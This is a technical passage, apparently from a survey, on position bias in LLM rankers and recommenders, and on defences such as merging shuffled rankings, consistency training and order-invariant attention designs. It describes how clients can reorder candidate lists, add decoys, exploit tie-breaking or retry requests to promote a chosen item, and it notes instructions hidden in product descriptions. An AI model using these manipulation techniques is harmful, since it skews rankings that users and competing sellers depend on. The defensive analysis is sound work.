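Tang and colleagues merge the rankings into the one that disagrees least with all of them, known as the Kemeny ranking:

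$$\bar{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\hat{\sigma}_i, \sigma)$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is the ranking from run $i$, $m$ is the number of runs, and $d$ counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders.

Suppose three runs return ABC, BAC and ACB. The ranking ABC has a distance of 0 from the first, 1 from the second (which reverses A and B) and 1 from the third (which reverses B and C), for a total of 2. BAC and ACB each have a total of 3, and the other three rankings have totals of 6 or 7. ABC has the lowest total, so it is the merged ranking.

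Finding the exact Kemeny ranking can take a very long time for large lists, because the number of possible rankings grows so fast with list length. For the list sizes that Tang and colleagues used, it took less than 0.05 seconds of processor time.

A Borda count is simpler. Each candidate gets a point for every candidate below it in each ranking, and the software sorts by total points. In the example, A has 5 points, B has 3 and C has 1, which again gives ABC. Reciprocal rank fusion instead adds up $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ for each candidate. In a list of 25, this makes the score gap between first and second place nearly twice the gap between 24th and 25th.

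The methods can disagree. If three runs return ABC and two return BCA, the Kemeny ranking is ABC, because A beats B in three of the five runs. Under a Borda count, B wins by 7 points to 6, because B never comes last and A comes last twice. Reciprocal rank fusion also puts B first. A Borda count depends on how far a candidate moves as well as the direction, so a few runs in which a lucky position lifts a candidate many places can outweigh the majority. This is a reason to prefer Kemeny when manipulation is a concern.

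The choice of merging method has little effect on ranking quality. In tests by Tang and colleagues, reciprocal rank fusion achieved 93.5% of Kemeny's improvement, and Borda scored about 0.4 points lower on a 100-point scale.

*Beyond Sampling* (Do, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model to merge the rankings. The model generates eight ranked lists, then ranks those lists against each other eight times, and an item gets the most credit for a high place in a highly ranked list. With GPT-4o on movies, this gave an nDCG@10 of 0.423, compared with 0.403 for picking the list that overlapped most with the others. But the second prompt has to present the lists in some order, so position bias could return during the merge, which can't happen with a fixed formula.

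### Which errors cancel out

Tang and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, the Kemeny ranking converges on the true ranking. The proof assumes that in every run a random subset of the candidates comes out in the correct order and that the rest land at random. A random placement gets a pair right half the time, and the correct subset raises that a little, so every pair is right with a probability of at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$, for some $\delta$ above zero. The chance that a majority of runs gets any of the pairs wrong is then at most:

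$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\, e^{-2m\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates. This falls quickly as the number of runs $m$ grows, but it can start very high. If there are 20 candidates and each pair is right in 70% of runs, the formula guarantees a fully correct ranking with 95% confidence only after about 100 runs. It is a cautious bound, and fewer runs would usually be enough.

The assumption about random errors is the weak point, because many errors recur in every order. Frohmann and colleagues separate the two kinds by writing a candidate's score as a sum:

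$$f(x, \pi) = \mu(x) + \delta(x, \pi)$$

Here $x$ is the query with its set of candidates, $\pi$ is the input order, $\mu$ is the average score over all orders, and $\delta$ is now the deviation caused by one particular order. Averaging over shuffles reduces $\delta$ but does not change $\mu$. If the model favors passages with recent dates, relies on a false sales claim or follows an instruction hidden in a product description, it does so wherever the candidate appears in the list, so the error remains in $\mu$.

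Merging the rankings favors whichever result the model produces most often, so it can make some results worse when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model picks the better of two products in 80% of candidate orders. A majority vote over seven random orders would be right 97% of the time. But if the model picks the better product in only 40% of orders, the same vote would be right 29% of the time.

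The average also depends on which candidates are in the list. A seller who adds a decoy that makes its own product look better can change $\mu$, and shuffling won't undo that.

Du merged four rankings by Borda count and measured how closely the split of top places between popular and niche items matched a split based on relevance. For both models tested, merging made the match closer on MovieLens but worse on KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos.

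### The original results and what came after

The 2023 results come from models that are now obsolete. Merging the rankings from 20 shuffles raised GPT-4's Kendall's tau for sorting ten arithmetic expressions from 0.835 to 0.896, and GPT-3.5's from 0.640 to 0.752. In these sorting tests, the merged ranking beat the best of the 20 individual runs. On one of two search collections, where the models ranked 20 passages retrieved by BM25, merging raised GPT-4's nDCG@10 from 0.609 to 0.649, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.610 to 0.615.

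RankVicuna, an open model trained for ranking, had mixed results. Its score rose by 0.019 and 0.002 on the two collections when BM25 supplied the passages, and fell by 0.005 and 0.007 when a stronger retriever did. Tang and colleagues suggest that RankVicuna had less room to improve because its training already included shuffled lists.

Korikov and colleagues applied the idea to scores instead of rankings. They shuffled 90 passages, split them into three batches of 30, and had the model grade every passage in a batch from 0 to 3. They repeated this with new shuffles and averaged each passage's grades. On the legal collection, going from one round to 15 raised GPT-4o's nDCG@10 from 0.438 to 0.513. When the model graded each passage in its own prompt, so that there was no candidate order, the same number of repetitions raised the score only from 0.449 to 0.468 and took 1,350 calls per query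 instead of 45. Reshuffling before each split also changes which passages share a prompt, so averaging evens out some of the effect of a passage's neighbours as well as its position.

The results of shuffling depended on batch size. With all 90 passages in one prompt, 15 shuffled rounds scored 0.451, compared with 0.485 for 15 rounds in the retriever's order. In prompts that long, the models struggled to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones in some parts of the list. Shuffling moves good passages to where the model is likely to miss them, while the retriever's order keeps most of them near the top. Splitting the list is still better than keeping the retriever's order, because it scored higher and removed the order's influence.

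In the most recent test with strong models, the task was to choose the most factual of four answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, gave the model each set of answers in seven orders and combined the scores, ranks and first-place votes. Accuracy on 300 questions rose from 86.0% to 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 86.3% to 89.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

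Those figures combine three repetitions of the method, or 21 calls per question. With a single repetition of seven calls, the gains were 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.7 points for Claude. As a control, the researchers sent the same order seven times and merged the answers. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points, so the improvement came from varying the order and not just from asking more often. The merging formula hardly mattered, since every weighting they tried beat a single call.

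Merging shuffled rankings can make the result more stable without making it more accurate. In their 2026 study of preference consistency, Bito and colleagues merged three shuffled rankings of 25 items by Borda count. Average tau rose from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80, so the share of pairs that two results ordered differently fell from 15–21% to 10–14%. The share of users with a relevant item in the top five changed by less than two percentage points, and in three of the six cases it fell slightly.

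### How many runs to pay for

A few runs seem to provide much of the improvement in quality. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, five runs gave an average of 67% of the benefit of 20 runs, and returns diminished sharply after five to ten. In a later single-repetition test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gained as much from three orders as from seven, although Claude kept improving up to seven.

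Making the results stable takes more runs. Frohmann and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs of models that had not been trained to ignore order, then used a fixed threshold to choose which passages to keep. The sets of passages kept still varied more than those from one run of a model that had been trained to ignore order. An operator who can train the model may therefore find it cheaper to train it to ignore order than to average many runs.

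The runs are independent, so they can happen at the same time. Tang and colleagues report that 20 parallel calls took at most 25% longer than one. The 20 calls still cost 20 times as much as one. Bito and colleagues also tested a method that picks the top candidate, removes it, reshuffles the rest and asks again. It reached a tau of 0.76 to 0.83, the highest in their study, but needed 25 sequential calls, which would be too slow for most search pages.

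Adaptive stopping saves money by adding runs only where they seem necessary. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tested it on pairs of documents or answers. They asked the model about each pair in both orders and stopped as soon as one candidate was ahead, up to a limit of 24 calls. Across three models, this took 3.1 to 9.4 calls on average, 81% fewer than always making 24, with the same accuracy. Using the model's stated confidence to stop earlier on ties that seemed unlikely to break raised the saving to 87%, with a small loss of accuracy.

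The method works because, for at least 93% of pairs, one of the two orders gave the same answer every time. Suppose the model always chooses A when A comes first, but with B first it chooses B twice and then A. After three calls in each order, A leads four to two, and further calls are unlikely to change the winner because the model will keep choosing A when A comes first.

The same experiments show why a single correction for the whole dataset isn't enough. On one set of answers, a model favoured the first candidate in 30% of pairs and the last in 33%, so correcting its average preference would have changed very little.

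Vardasbi and colleagues tested only pairs, and the shortcut is riskier for lists. In Du's experiments, disagreement between two orders of a list poorly predicted how much new orders would disagree. Starting with four orders clearly improved the prediction in only one of four settings. Du also tried using the disagreement between two orders to decide which lists should get four more runs. In 7 of 12 settings, another policy that used no more compute did at least as well on both quality measures.

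Early stopping also makes the ranking easier to manipulate. A ranking merged from only two runs has had little averaging, so a client who repeats the request is more likely to get a favourable result by chance. Where manipulation is a concern, a fixed number of runs is safer.

### Keeping the client's order out

For security, the server has to do the shuffling, because a client that wants to promote a candidate could skip it.

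The server's shuffles must also be independent of the order the client sent. Huang and colleagues used the same fixed rearrangements for every question, which is sensible in an experiment because others can reproduce it. In a public service, fixed rearrangements would let the client's order determine every prompt. If the seven rearrangements moved the candidate in 4th place to good positions more often than other candidates, a client could learn this by trial and error and always list its favourite 4th.

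Bito and colleagues may have seen a leak of this kind. After they merged three shuffled rankings, a candidate's chance of reaching the top five still varied with its position in the incoming list, though less than before. Truly independent shuffles should have removed this effect entirely. The paper doesn't explain why some of it remained, but an operator who finds the same pattern should check whether the original order is still influencing the result.

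Ties are one such path. Korikov and colleagues broke ties by the order of the initial list. This common choice is harmless when the operator's own retriever supplies the list, but a client that supplies it can put its candidate first and win every tie. The usual repair for incomplete answers, which appends missing candidates in their original order, gives the client the same advantage. In both cases the server should use a secret random order instead.

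Shuffling only partly removes the effect of candidate order when a list is ranked in sliding windows. Tang and colleagues handled lists of 100 by shuffling the passages inside each window. This balances positions within the window, but the incoming order still decides which window a candidate starts in, and a candidate at the bottom has to move up through all nine windows to reach the top. It also takes 180 calls, with 20 shuffles in each of the nine windows. The method of Korikov and colleagues avoids this climb by grading every candidate in shuffled batches.

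### What a client gains by asking again

Even if the client's order has no influence, reshuffling for each request gives slightly different rankings, so a client can repeat a request and keep the ranking it likes best.

Averaging several runs reduces the gain from picking the best of many tries. Suppose a candidate's rank varies across independent runs following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 places. The best of 50 tries would then be about 6.7 places better than the candidate's average rank. If the service averages 20 runs for each answer, the standard deviation falls to $3/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.67, and the best of 50 tries gains about 1.5 places. The table gives the expected gain for other numbers of runs. These figures are calculated from the assumptions above, not measured on a ranker.

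| Runs averaged per answer | Gain from best of 10 tries | Gain from best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 places | 6.7 places |
| 3 | 2.7 places | 3.9 places |
| 5 | 2.1 places | 3.0 places |
| 10 | 1.5 places | 2.1 places |
| 20 | 1.0 place | 1.5 places |

Five runs may be enough for ranking quality, but in this illustration a persistent client gains twice as much with five runs as with 20. Limiting each client to ten tries per list also reduces the gain, and it requires no extra model calls. With five runs and ten tries, the gain is about the same as with ten runs and 50 tries.

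The operator can also store the first answer and return it whenever the same query arrives with the same candidates in any order, so repeating the request gains the client nothing. A client could still get a new answer by making a trivial change, such as adding a space to a description or swapping one irrelevant candidate for another. The server should therefore clean up the text before comparing requests and count near-identical lists towards the same limit.

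### Choosing how to shuffle

The operator can order the candidates in several ways, which differ in cost and in what they leave for an attacker to exploit.

| Method | Model runs | What an identical retry gains | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random shuffles | As many as the operator chooses | A new draw | Clients can keep the luckiest answer |
| Fixed sort by identifier | 1 | Nothing | Sellers can choose identifiers that sort well |
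| Secret keyed shuffle | 1 or more | Nothing | Small changes to the request give a new draw |
| Rotations | One per candidate for full balance | Nothing, if the starting order is fixed and secret | Candidates keep mostly the same neighbours |

Sorting by identifier makes the result reproducible with a single run, but Frohmann and colleagues point out that the model still depends on the order. Fixing the order only repeats one of the possible order-dependent results. If the identifier is a product name or web address, the seller may be able to choose one that sorts early, much as tradespeople once named their firms "AAA" to come first in the phone book. Even without manipulation, the same products would get the good positions in every search.

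A shuffle based on a secret key always produces the same order for the same request, but nobody without the key can predict that order. The server combines the key with the query, the set of candidates and each candidate's identifier, runs the result through a cryptographic hash function, and sorts the candidates by the output. If the query and the set were left out, each product would have a fixed place in the sorting for every search, and a seller could register several identifiers and keep whichever sold best.

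One keyed shuffle still gives some candidates better positions than others, so the ranker should still run several times, using a keyed shuffle to set the order for each run. The server can include the run number in the shuffle calculation to get a different order each time. An auditor with the key can later reconstruct every prompt, which is harder with fresh random shuffles unless the server logs them.

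Rotations spread candidates across positions more evenly than random shuffles do. For four candidates, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each candidate in every position once. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest using rotations to extend their method from pairs to lists, because the number of runs grows only linearly with the list's length. However, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so any effect A has on the next candidate falls mostly on B. A client that controlled the starting order could choose its candidate's neighbours, so the server should secretly shuffle the list before rotating it.

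A full set of rotations for 25 candidates takes 25 runs, but a partial set is useful too. Five runs, each shifted five places from the last, put every candidate once in each fifth of the list. With five random shuffles, a given candidate has a 33% chance of never appearing in the first fifth. For a few runs, a secret keyed shuffle followed by evenly spaced rotations is probably best, although none of these studies compares the four methods under attack.

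### The attack test that is still missing

Zhang and colleagues list averaging over 20 orders among the defences for their movie recommender. Averaging raised nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.848. They also give a promo@5, the share of targets that reordering can promote into the top five, of approximately zero, but they inferred this from how the averaged scores behaved and did not run the attack against the averaged ranker. Later studies don't seem to have tested this either. Bito and colleagues and Frohmann and colleagues measured how stable averaged results are under random orders, but neither team searched for an order that would promote a chosen candidate.

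No experiment is needed to show that the client's order can't affect the result if the server's shuffles are secret and independent of the incoming list. Some targets could still reach the top five through luck, but how many is uncertain. Without averaging, the best of 50 orders improved a target's rank by a mean of 3.34 places. Under the same assumptions as the illustration above, averaging 20 runs would cut this to about 0.75 places, which is too little to promote most targets but could be enough for one that normally ranks just outside the top five.

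An operator can test the whole service, including the shuffling, merging and tie-breaking, as the ranker under attack. The operator sends each list 50 times in the same order, with caching turned off, and then in 50 different orders. Promotions in the first set are due to chance. If the second set has clearly more promotions, the client's order is still affecting the result.

With 300 lists and 20 runs per answer, each set of trials takes 300,000 model calls. The operator can estimate the part due to luck with only 60,000 calls by saving 200 shuffled rankings per list, then repeatedly drawing 20 of them at random and merging them to simulate new answers. This can't reveal a leak, so the operator should still run a smaller number of lists through the complete service in different orders.

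## Changing the ranker so that order matters less

Merging rankings from several shuffled candidate lists leaves the model unchanged but requires several runs per request. Changing the ranker can instead make a single run depend less on order. Rewording the prompt is the easiest change but has almost no effect. Further training can greatly reduce the effect of order, and changing the attention pattern can remove it, though this often lowers ranking quality somewhat.

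### Telling the model to ignore order

Zhang and colleagues tested five new instructions on the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B movie ranker they had attacked, changing nothing else. In one they described the candidates as an unordered set, in another they told the model to ignore position, and in a third they gave it the persona of a "position-invariant" ranker. In the other two they asked for step-by-step reasoning and set out numbered rules. Promo@5, the share of targets that reordering can lift into the top five, was between 0.120 and 0.130 for all five, compared with 0.120 for the original instruction.

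The step-by-step wording had little chance of working, because this ranker scores a candidate by the probability it gives to the candidate's text. It never writes anything, so it can't follow an instruction to reason step by step. A chat model might respond better, but the same instruction did little for the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested, even though those agents write out their reasons.

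Rearranging the prompt can improve quality without making the ranking more stable. Frohmann and colleagues split BM25's top 100 passages into five prompts of 20 and had the model grade each passage from 0 to 3. When they assigned passages to the prompts in turn, so that each prompt held a mix of strong and weak ones, nDCG@10 rose from 0.370 to 0.422. But given two shuffles of the same list, the model put about 30% of pairs in opposite orders, the same as before. Correcting the model's output probabilities left that figure at 29%. An operator who looked only at nDCG@10 might think that mixing the passages had fixed the problem.

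### Training on shuffled lists

Shuffling the candidates in each training list stops a ranker from learning that early candidates tend to be relevant, and it adds no computation when the model is served.

How much shuffling the training lists helps seems to depend on how skewed they were beforehand. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on passages in the retriever's order. Its average nDCG@10 on ten search collections was 50.2 (out of 100) with the input in that order and 40.3 after a shuffle. For a model trained on randomly shuffled lists, the score fell only from 51.6 to 49.8.

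In the movie recommender, by contrast, shuffled training raised nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.849 but barely affected the attack. Reordering promoted 36 of 300 targets before the training and 35 after it. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues had already inserted relevant items at random positions, so there was less for the shuffling to correct. The tests also measure different things, since a ranker can do well on an average shuffle even if a few of the 50 orders an attacker tries promote the target.

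Frohmann and colleagues found a larger benefit in passage ranking. Training on two shuffled copies of each list cut the share of pairs that changed order from 20.9% to 12.9%. They measured this using random shuffles, not an attack.

### Giving more weight to neglected positions

Qiao and colleagues' method, DebiasFirst, goes further than random shuffling in two ways. First, it shuffles each training list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups, so that every passage appears in each part of the list.

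The second is inverse propensity weighting, a technique that search engineers already used to correct for users' habit of clicking on the top results. Here, the propensity is how often a ranker moves a passage from a given input position to a given output rank when the input order is random:

$$\omega_{i,r} = \frac{\text{number of passages moved from input position } i \text{ to rank } r}{\text{number of passages ranked}}$$

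During training, the method divides the penalty for misordering two passages by both passages' propensities, so rare moves count for more.

Suppose a ranker processes 1,000 shuffled lists of 20 passages, or 20,000 passages in all. It ranks the passage in input position 1 first in 100 lists and the passage in position 20 first in only 25, whereas without position bias each would come first in about 50. The propensities are 100/20,000 = 0.005 for position 1 and 25/20,000 = 0.00125 for position 20. Dividing the penalty by these propensities multiplies it by 200 for position 1 and 800 for position 20. Other things being equal, a mistake about the best passage therefore counts four times as much when that passage is last in the input as when it is first.

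DebiasFirst scored 52.4 with the retriever's order and 52.0 after a shuffle, so order hardly affected its average quality. Either half of the method provides most of that stability by itself. Rotation alone scored 51.9 in both conditions, and weighting with ordinary random shuffling scored 52.5 and 51.9. Rotation is easier to implement and needs no estimate of the bias. Another weakness of the weights is that Qiao and colleagues estimated them from an earlier ranker, whose bias may differ from that of the model being trained.

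DebiasFirst was tested with 20 different input orders on each of two test collections. On one collection, a single run of DebiasFirst beat the merged result of 20 shuffled runs of that earlier ranker with every input order. On the other, it did so with 17 of the 20. Training took about seven hours on four A100 processors and needs to be done only once.

DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr, a ranker trained with random shuffling, when the relevant passage was in one of the first three positions. All the tests used 20 passages per prompt, so they don't show whether the method works with 100.

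### Penalising disagreement between orders

Shuffled training shows the model different orders but never asks it to treat them alike. A consistency penalty does. Zhang and colleagues had the model score each training list in two random orders, converted each set of scores $s$ into probabilities that add up to 1, and penalised the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(\pi_1)} \,\|\, p^{(\pi_2)}\right), \qquad p^{(\pi)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(s^{(\pi)}\right)$$

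The first term is the usual penalty for bad rankings, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two orders, and $\lambda$, set to 1 in the paper, controls how much consistency matters. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training pushes it towards zero. If one order gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other gives them 30%, 60% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.21.

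With the penalty, reordering could lift only 0.7% of targets into the top five on MovieLens, compared with 12% before. The share fell from 48% to 6.7% on Amazon Books and from 29.7% to 4.7% on Amazon Fashion. This is a large improvement, and the ranker still needs only one run per request. But the model can still see the order and nothing prevents it from using that information, so the penalty is no guarantee. On Books, reordering promoted 20 of the 300 targets even with the penalty. The test suggested earlier for services that outsiders can manipulate allows only one promotion in 300, so even the two on MovieLens would narrowly fail it.

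Quality fell on all three datasets (on MovieLens, from 0.829 to 0.777). That loss may be avoidable, since Frohmann and colleagues saw none with a similar penalty, which used the squared distance between each passage's score and its average score over two orders. The share of pairs that changed order fell from 20.9% to 8.3%, while nDCG@10 went from 0.449 to 0.459. They chose the strength of the penalty using held-out data, whereas Zhang and colleagues report only one setting. The tasks also differ, so an operator should try several values of $\lambda$ before accepting a drop in quality.

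The ranking term is essential because a model could satisfy the consistency term perfectly by giving every candidate the same score. Frohmann and colleagues found that without the ranking term, their model became consistent but useless.

Their penalty also needs less labelled data than the main alternative, averaging a teacher model's scores over ten orders and training on the averages. With 1,000 training queries, the penalty produced a more stable ranker than the averaged scores did with 30,000. It also produced the more stable ranker on all 12 base models they tried. The penalty requires scoring two orders, which roughly doubles the computation in each training step.

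### Hiding the order from the model

A ranker can't depend on candidate order if order never enters its calculations. Bito and colleagues introduced a permutation-invariant ranker, InvariRank, in *One Pass, Any Order*. It puts all the candidates in one prompt but changes how the model processes them in two ways.

The first is an attention mask, a table of which tokens may draw on which others. Each candidate's tokens can draw on the user's history and on earlier tokens of the same candidate, but not on any other candidate. The second change gives every candidate the same position numbers. Suppose the instruction and history take up 100 tokens, movie A has 30 and movie B has 20. An ordinary model numbers A's tokens 101 to 130 and B's 131 to 150, or B's 101 to 120 and A's 121 to 150 if B comes first. InvariRank always numbers A's tokens 101 to 130 and B's 101 to 120. The score of candidate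 $i$ is then

$$s_i = g(H, c_i)$$

where $H$ is the history and $c_i$ is the candidate's own text. The earlier candidates and the candidate's position, which affect an ordinary ranker's score, have dropped out.

Neither change is enough alone. With only the mask, B is still 30 tokens farther from the history when it comes second, and the rotary encoding makes attention depend on that distance. With only shared positions, B can still attend to A's text when it comes second but not when it comes first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, promo@5 was 0.070 with the mask alone, 0.090 with shared positions alone, and 0.000 with both.

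Bito and colleagues measured the stability of the same three designs. Kendall's tau was 0.919 with the mask alone, 0.539 with shared positions alone and 0.988 with both. Despite the high tau for the mask alone, a mask-only ranker still allowed more than half as many promotions as the ordinary one. Bito and colleagues' position-only ranker also ranked very poorly, while Zhang and colleagues' lost little quality, so the two evidently behaved quite differently.

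InvariRank compares candidates with each other only during training, through a loss that takes their scores in pairs and gives the most weight to pairs whose swap would change nDCG most. When the model ranks a real list, it scores each candidate without reference to the others, so it can't detect that two products are nearly identical or that one is a better version of another.

Isolating candidates from each other also prevents some attacks that don't depend on order. A seller can't raise its product's score by adding a decoy to the list. Hidden instructions in one candidate can't change the other candidates' scores, though they can still change the score of the candidate that contains them.

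### Comparing candidates without giving them an order

A model can ignore order even when information passes between the candidates. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) adapts language models to read prompts that mix ordinary text with sets, such as a question and its possible answers. It too numbers every option from the same starting point and stops the options from attending to one another directly. But the question can attend to every option, and every option to the question, so information can pass between options through the shared text. InvariRank blocks that route because its shared text can't attend to the candidates.

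The mask between options hides their order and also keeps each option's words together. Suppose a set contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful". With shared position numbers, "Paris" and "London" have the same number, and so do "great" and "awful". If every token could attend to every other, the model could not distinguish this set from one containing "Paris is awful" and "London is great".

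Egressy and Stühmer prove that their design, Set-LLM, gives the same output for every order of a set. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 56% over all orders of the options but answered only 27% of questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 65% on both measures with the same model and training data. Across five models and four tests, it beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, so invariance did not generally reduce accuracy. These questions had two to five options, so the results may not carry over to ranking 25 products.

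The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and a new input order can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Egressy and Stühmer found that the inconsistencies disappeared only when they ran the model at 32-bit precision, which is slower than the 16-bit format they used in training. Rounding may also explain why InvariRank's tau is about 0.99 rather than 1, and why reordering promoted one of 300 Fashion targets. Operators should run the attack test at the precision they use in production.

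*Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes SCaLR, a design for longer lists. The model encodes each passage separately, with identical position numbers, and then reads a row of passage identifiers at the end of the prompt. Each identifier can attend to all the passages but not to the other identifiers, and the model turns it into a score that takes the competing passages into account. During training, the method also scores each passage alone and uses that score to keep scores from different prompts on the same scale. Software can then sort 100 passages from several prompts without a sliding window.

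Ren and colleagues got an average nDCG@10 of 56.8 on ten collections when they ranked passages by the scores that depend on the other passages, compared with 55.3 for the separate scores. Reversing or shuffling the input lowered nDCG@10 by at most one point on any of four collections. This is good evidence that ranking quality is stable, but not that the ranking is invariant to input order, since the identifiers still appear in some order and the input order can determine which passages share a prompt. They didn't try to promote a chosen passage.

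SCaLR is also faster than RankZephyr, which writes out its rankings and uses sliding windows. On the same machine, RankZephyr took about 23 times as long, and it took more than five minutes to rank 1,000 passages. Neither ranker used the usual software for speeding up language models, so the gap could differ in production.

### Scoring candidates one at a time

Pointwise scoring leaves no candidate order to exploit, needs no access to the model's weights and works with commercial services. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its promo@5 was 0, but its nDCG@10 was 0.763, the lowest of the methods compared. A ranker unaffected by order can still rank candidates wrongly, and the pointwise ranker put 47 of the 300 unwanted targets in the top five whatever the order.

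Like the pointwise ranker, InvariRank doesn't compare candidates at ranking time, so its higher score of 0.784 must come from differences in training or other details of the set-up. A better-trained pointwise ranker might therefore close the gap.

Frohmann and colleagues' results support this for search. A model trained to score passages separately reached 0.466, compared with 0.459 for the model trained with their consistency penalty on batches of 20, a difference within the margin of error. Scoring passages together mattered more when a question needed two passages to answer, raising nDCG@10 by 0.043.

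They also found that the pointwise model learned better from a teacher that had graded passages in batches than from one that had graded them separately, with a gain of 0.029. An operator can therefore keep some of the benefit of comparison by using a teacher that compares candidates before deployment and a deployed model that scores them separately. Separate scoring is still slower, because the model has to process the query and instructions again for every candidate. Batching cut the time per query by 45%.

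R2Rank, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose in *Reasoning to Rank*, adds reasoning to pointwise scoring. The model writes an assessment of one candidate, checks it for mistakes and reaches a conclusion, which a small added network converts into a score. Training rewards the whole list's nDCG. Since sorting gives no smooth signal to learn from, the method treats the scores as the odds of a random draw:

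$$P(\tau \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{\tau(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}$$

Here $\tau(k)$ is the candidate in place $k$ of the ranking. If $e^s$ is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the ranking ABC has probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. A small change in a score changes these probabilities slightly, so the model can learn from the reward.

R2Rank, with 3 billion parameters, beat DeepSeek-R1, which ranked the whole list in one prompt, on three of four datasets. On musical instruments, for example, R2Rank's nDCG@10 was 0.564, compared with 0.512 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger but wasn't trained for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring candidates separately. R2Rank also has to write out its reasoning for each candidate, so a list of 20 requires 20 pieces of reasoning.

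R2Rank remains sensitive to the order of the user's past purchases. Shuffling that history changed its scores much more than those of two conventional recommenders. A client that supplies both the history and the candidates could try reordering the history instead.

### The order of options in a scoring rubric

A pointwise prompt often contains a rubric that lists the possible scores and describes each one, and the model may favour certain places in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models with five-point rubrics, putting each score in every place in the list. An unbiased model would choose each place 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time.

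Averaging scores over ten rubric orders, instead of using one fixed order, changed which of four answers was rated highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, which are common when a model gives whole-number scores. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria also moved one criterion's average by as much as 0.8 points out of 5.

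Asking the models to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original strength. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%. Averaging over different rubric orders worked better. Using three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human raters that using ten gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement.

If the operator writes the rubric and uses it for every candidate, a client can't exploit this bias by reordering its list, so it is mainly an accuracy problem. Clients who write their own rubrics can manipulate the order within the rubric as well.

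### Comparing quality, exposure and cost

The table brings together Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B with lists of 25. A dash means that they report no figure.

| Change to the ranker | nDCG@10, MovieLens | promo@5, MovieLens | nDCG@10, Books | promo@5, Books | Model runs per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.829 | 0.120 | 0.618 | 0.480 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore order | – | 0.120–0.130 | – | – | 1 |
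| Shuffled training lists | 0.849 | 0.117 | – | – | 1 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.777 | 0.007 | 0.552 | 0.067 | 1 |
| Attention mask only | 0.783 | 0.070 | – | – | 1 |
| Shared positions only | 0.769 | 0.090 | – | – | 1 |
| Mask and shared positions | 0.784 | 0.000 | 0.510 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Pointwise scoring | 0.763 | 0.000 | – | 0.000 | 25 |
| Average of 20 shuffles | 0.848 | about 0 (inferred) | – | – | 20 |

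On MovieLens, exact invariance is at least as good as the consistency penalty on both measures. On Fashion, both have an nDCG@10 of 0.424, but invariance allows fewer promotions. The penalty has an advantage only on Books, where exact invariance cuts quality by 17%, from 0.618 to 0.510.

The loss on Books may not be typical. In Bito and colleagues' own tests, InvariRank lost 6% on Books with the same model, 10% on Books with Mistral-7B, and 2% to 4% on MovieLens. An operator can't predict the loss from the published figures and has to measure it on its own lists.

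Zhang and colleagues also trained a ranker based on T5, an older type of model whose encoder reads text in both directions. It had the highest nDCG@10 on MovieLens, 0.876, and a promo@5 of 0.057, less than half that of the ordinary ranker. The two rankers also differed in size, training and scoring method, so reading in both directions may not explain these results. Still, better security doesn't always reduce ranking quality, and an operator choosing a new ranker should compare several types before modifying one.

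### Choosing a method

An operator without access to the model's weights can either score each candidate separately (pointwise scoring) or have the server shuffle the candidates several times and merge the resulting rankings. Pointwise scoring is safer for a short list, or one whose candidates can be judged separately, because a client gains nothing by reordering them. It needs more calls as the list grows, but the calls are short and can run at the same time. If the candidates need to be compared, server-side shuffling is better, with a limit on repeated requests.

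If the operator can change the ranker's weights, the choice of method depends on what an attacker could gain. When the operator's own retriever sets the order and nobody outside can choose it, a consistency penalty is probably enough. It lets the ranker keep comparing candidates with each other, doesn't slow responses and can be tuned to protect quality. Rotating the candidates in the training lists is a simpler first step.

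If clients submit the lists and a higher rank is worth more to them than the requests needed to find an order that produces it, the operator should use a design whose ranking doesn't depend on candidate order. Combining the mask with shared positions does this in one run, so it suits services that must respond quickly. The published tests used 25 candidates, so a service with much longer lists should first test quality at full length. Pointwise scoring gives the same protection where a slower response is acceptable.

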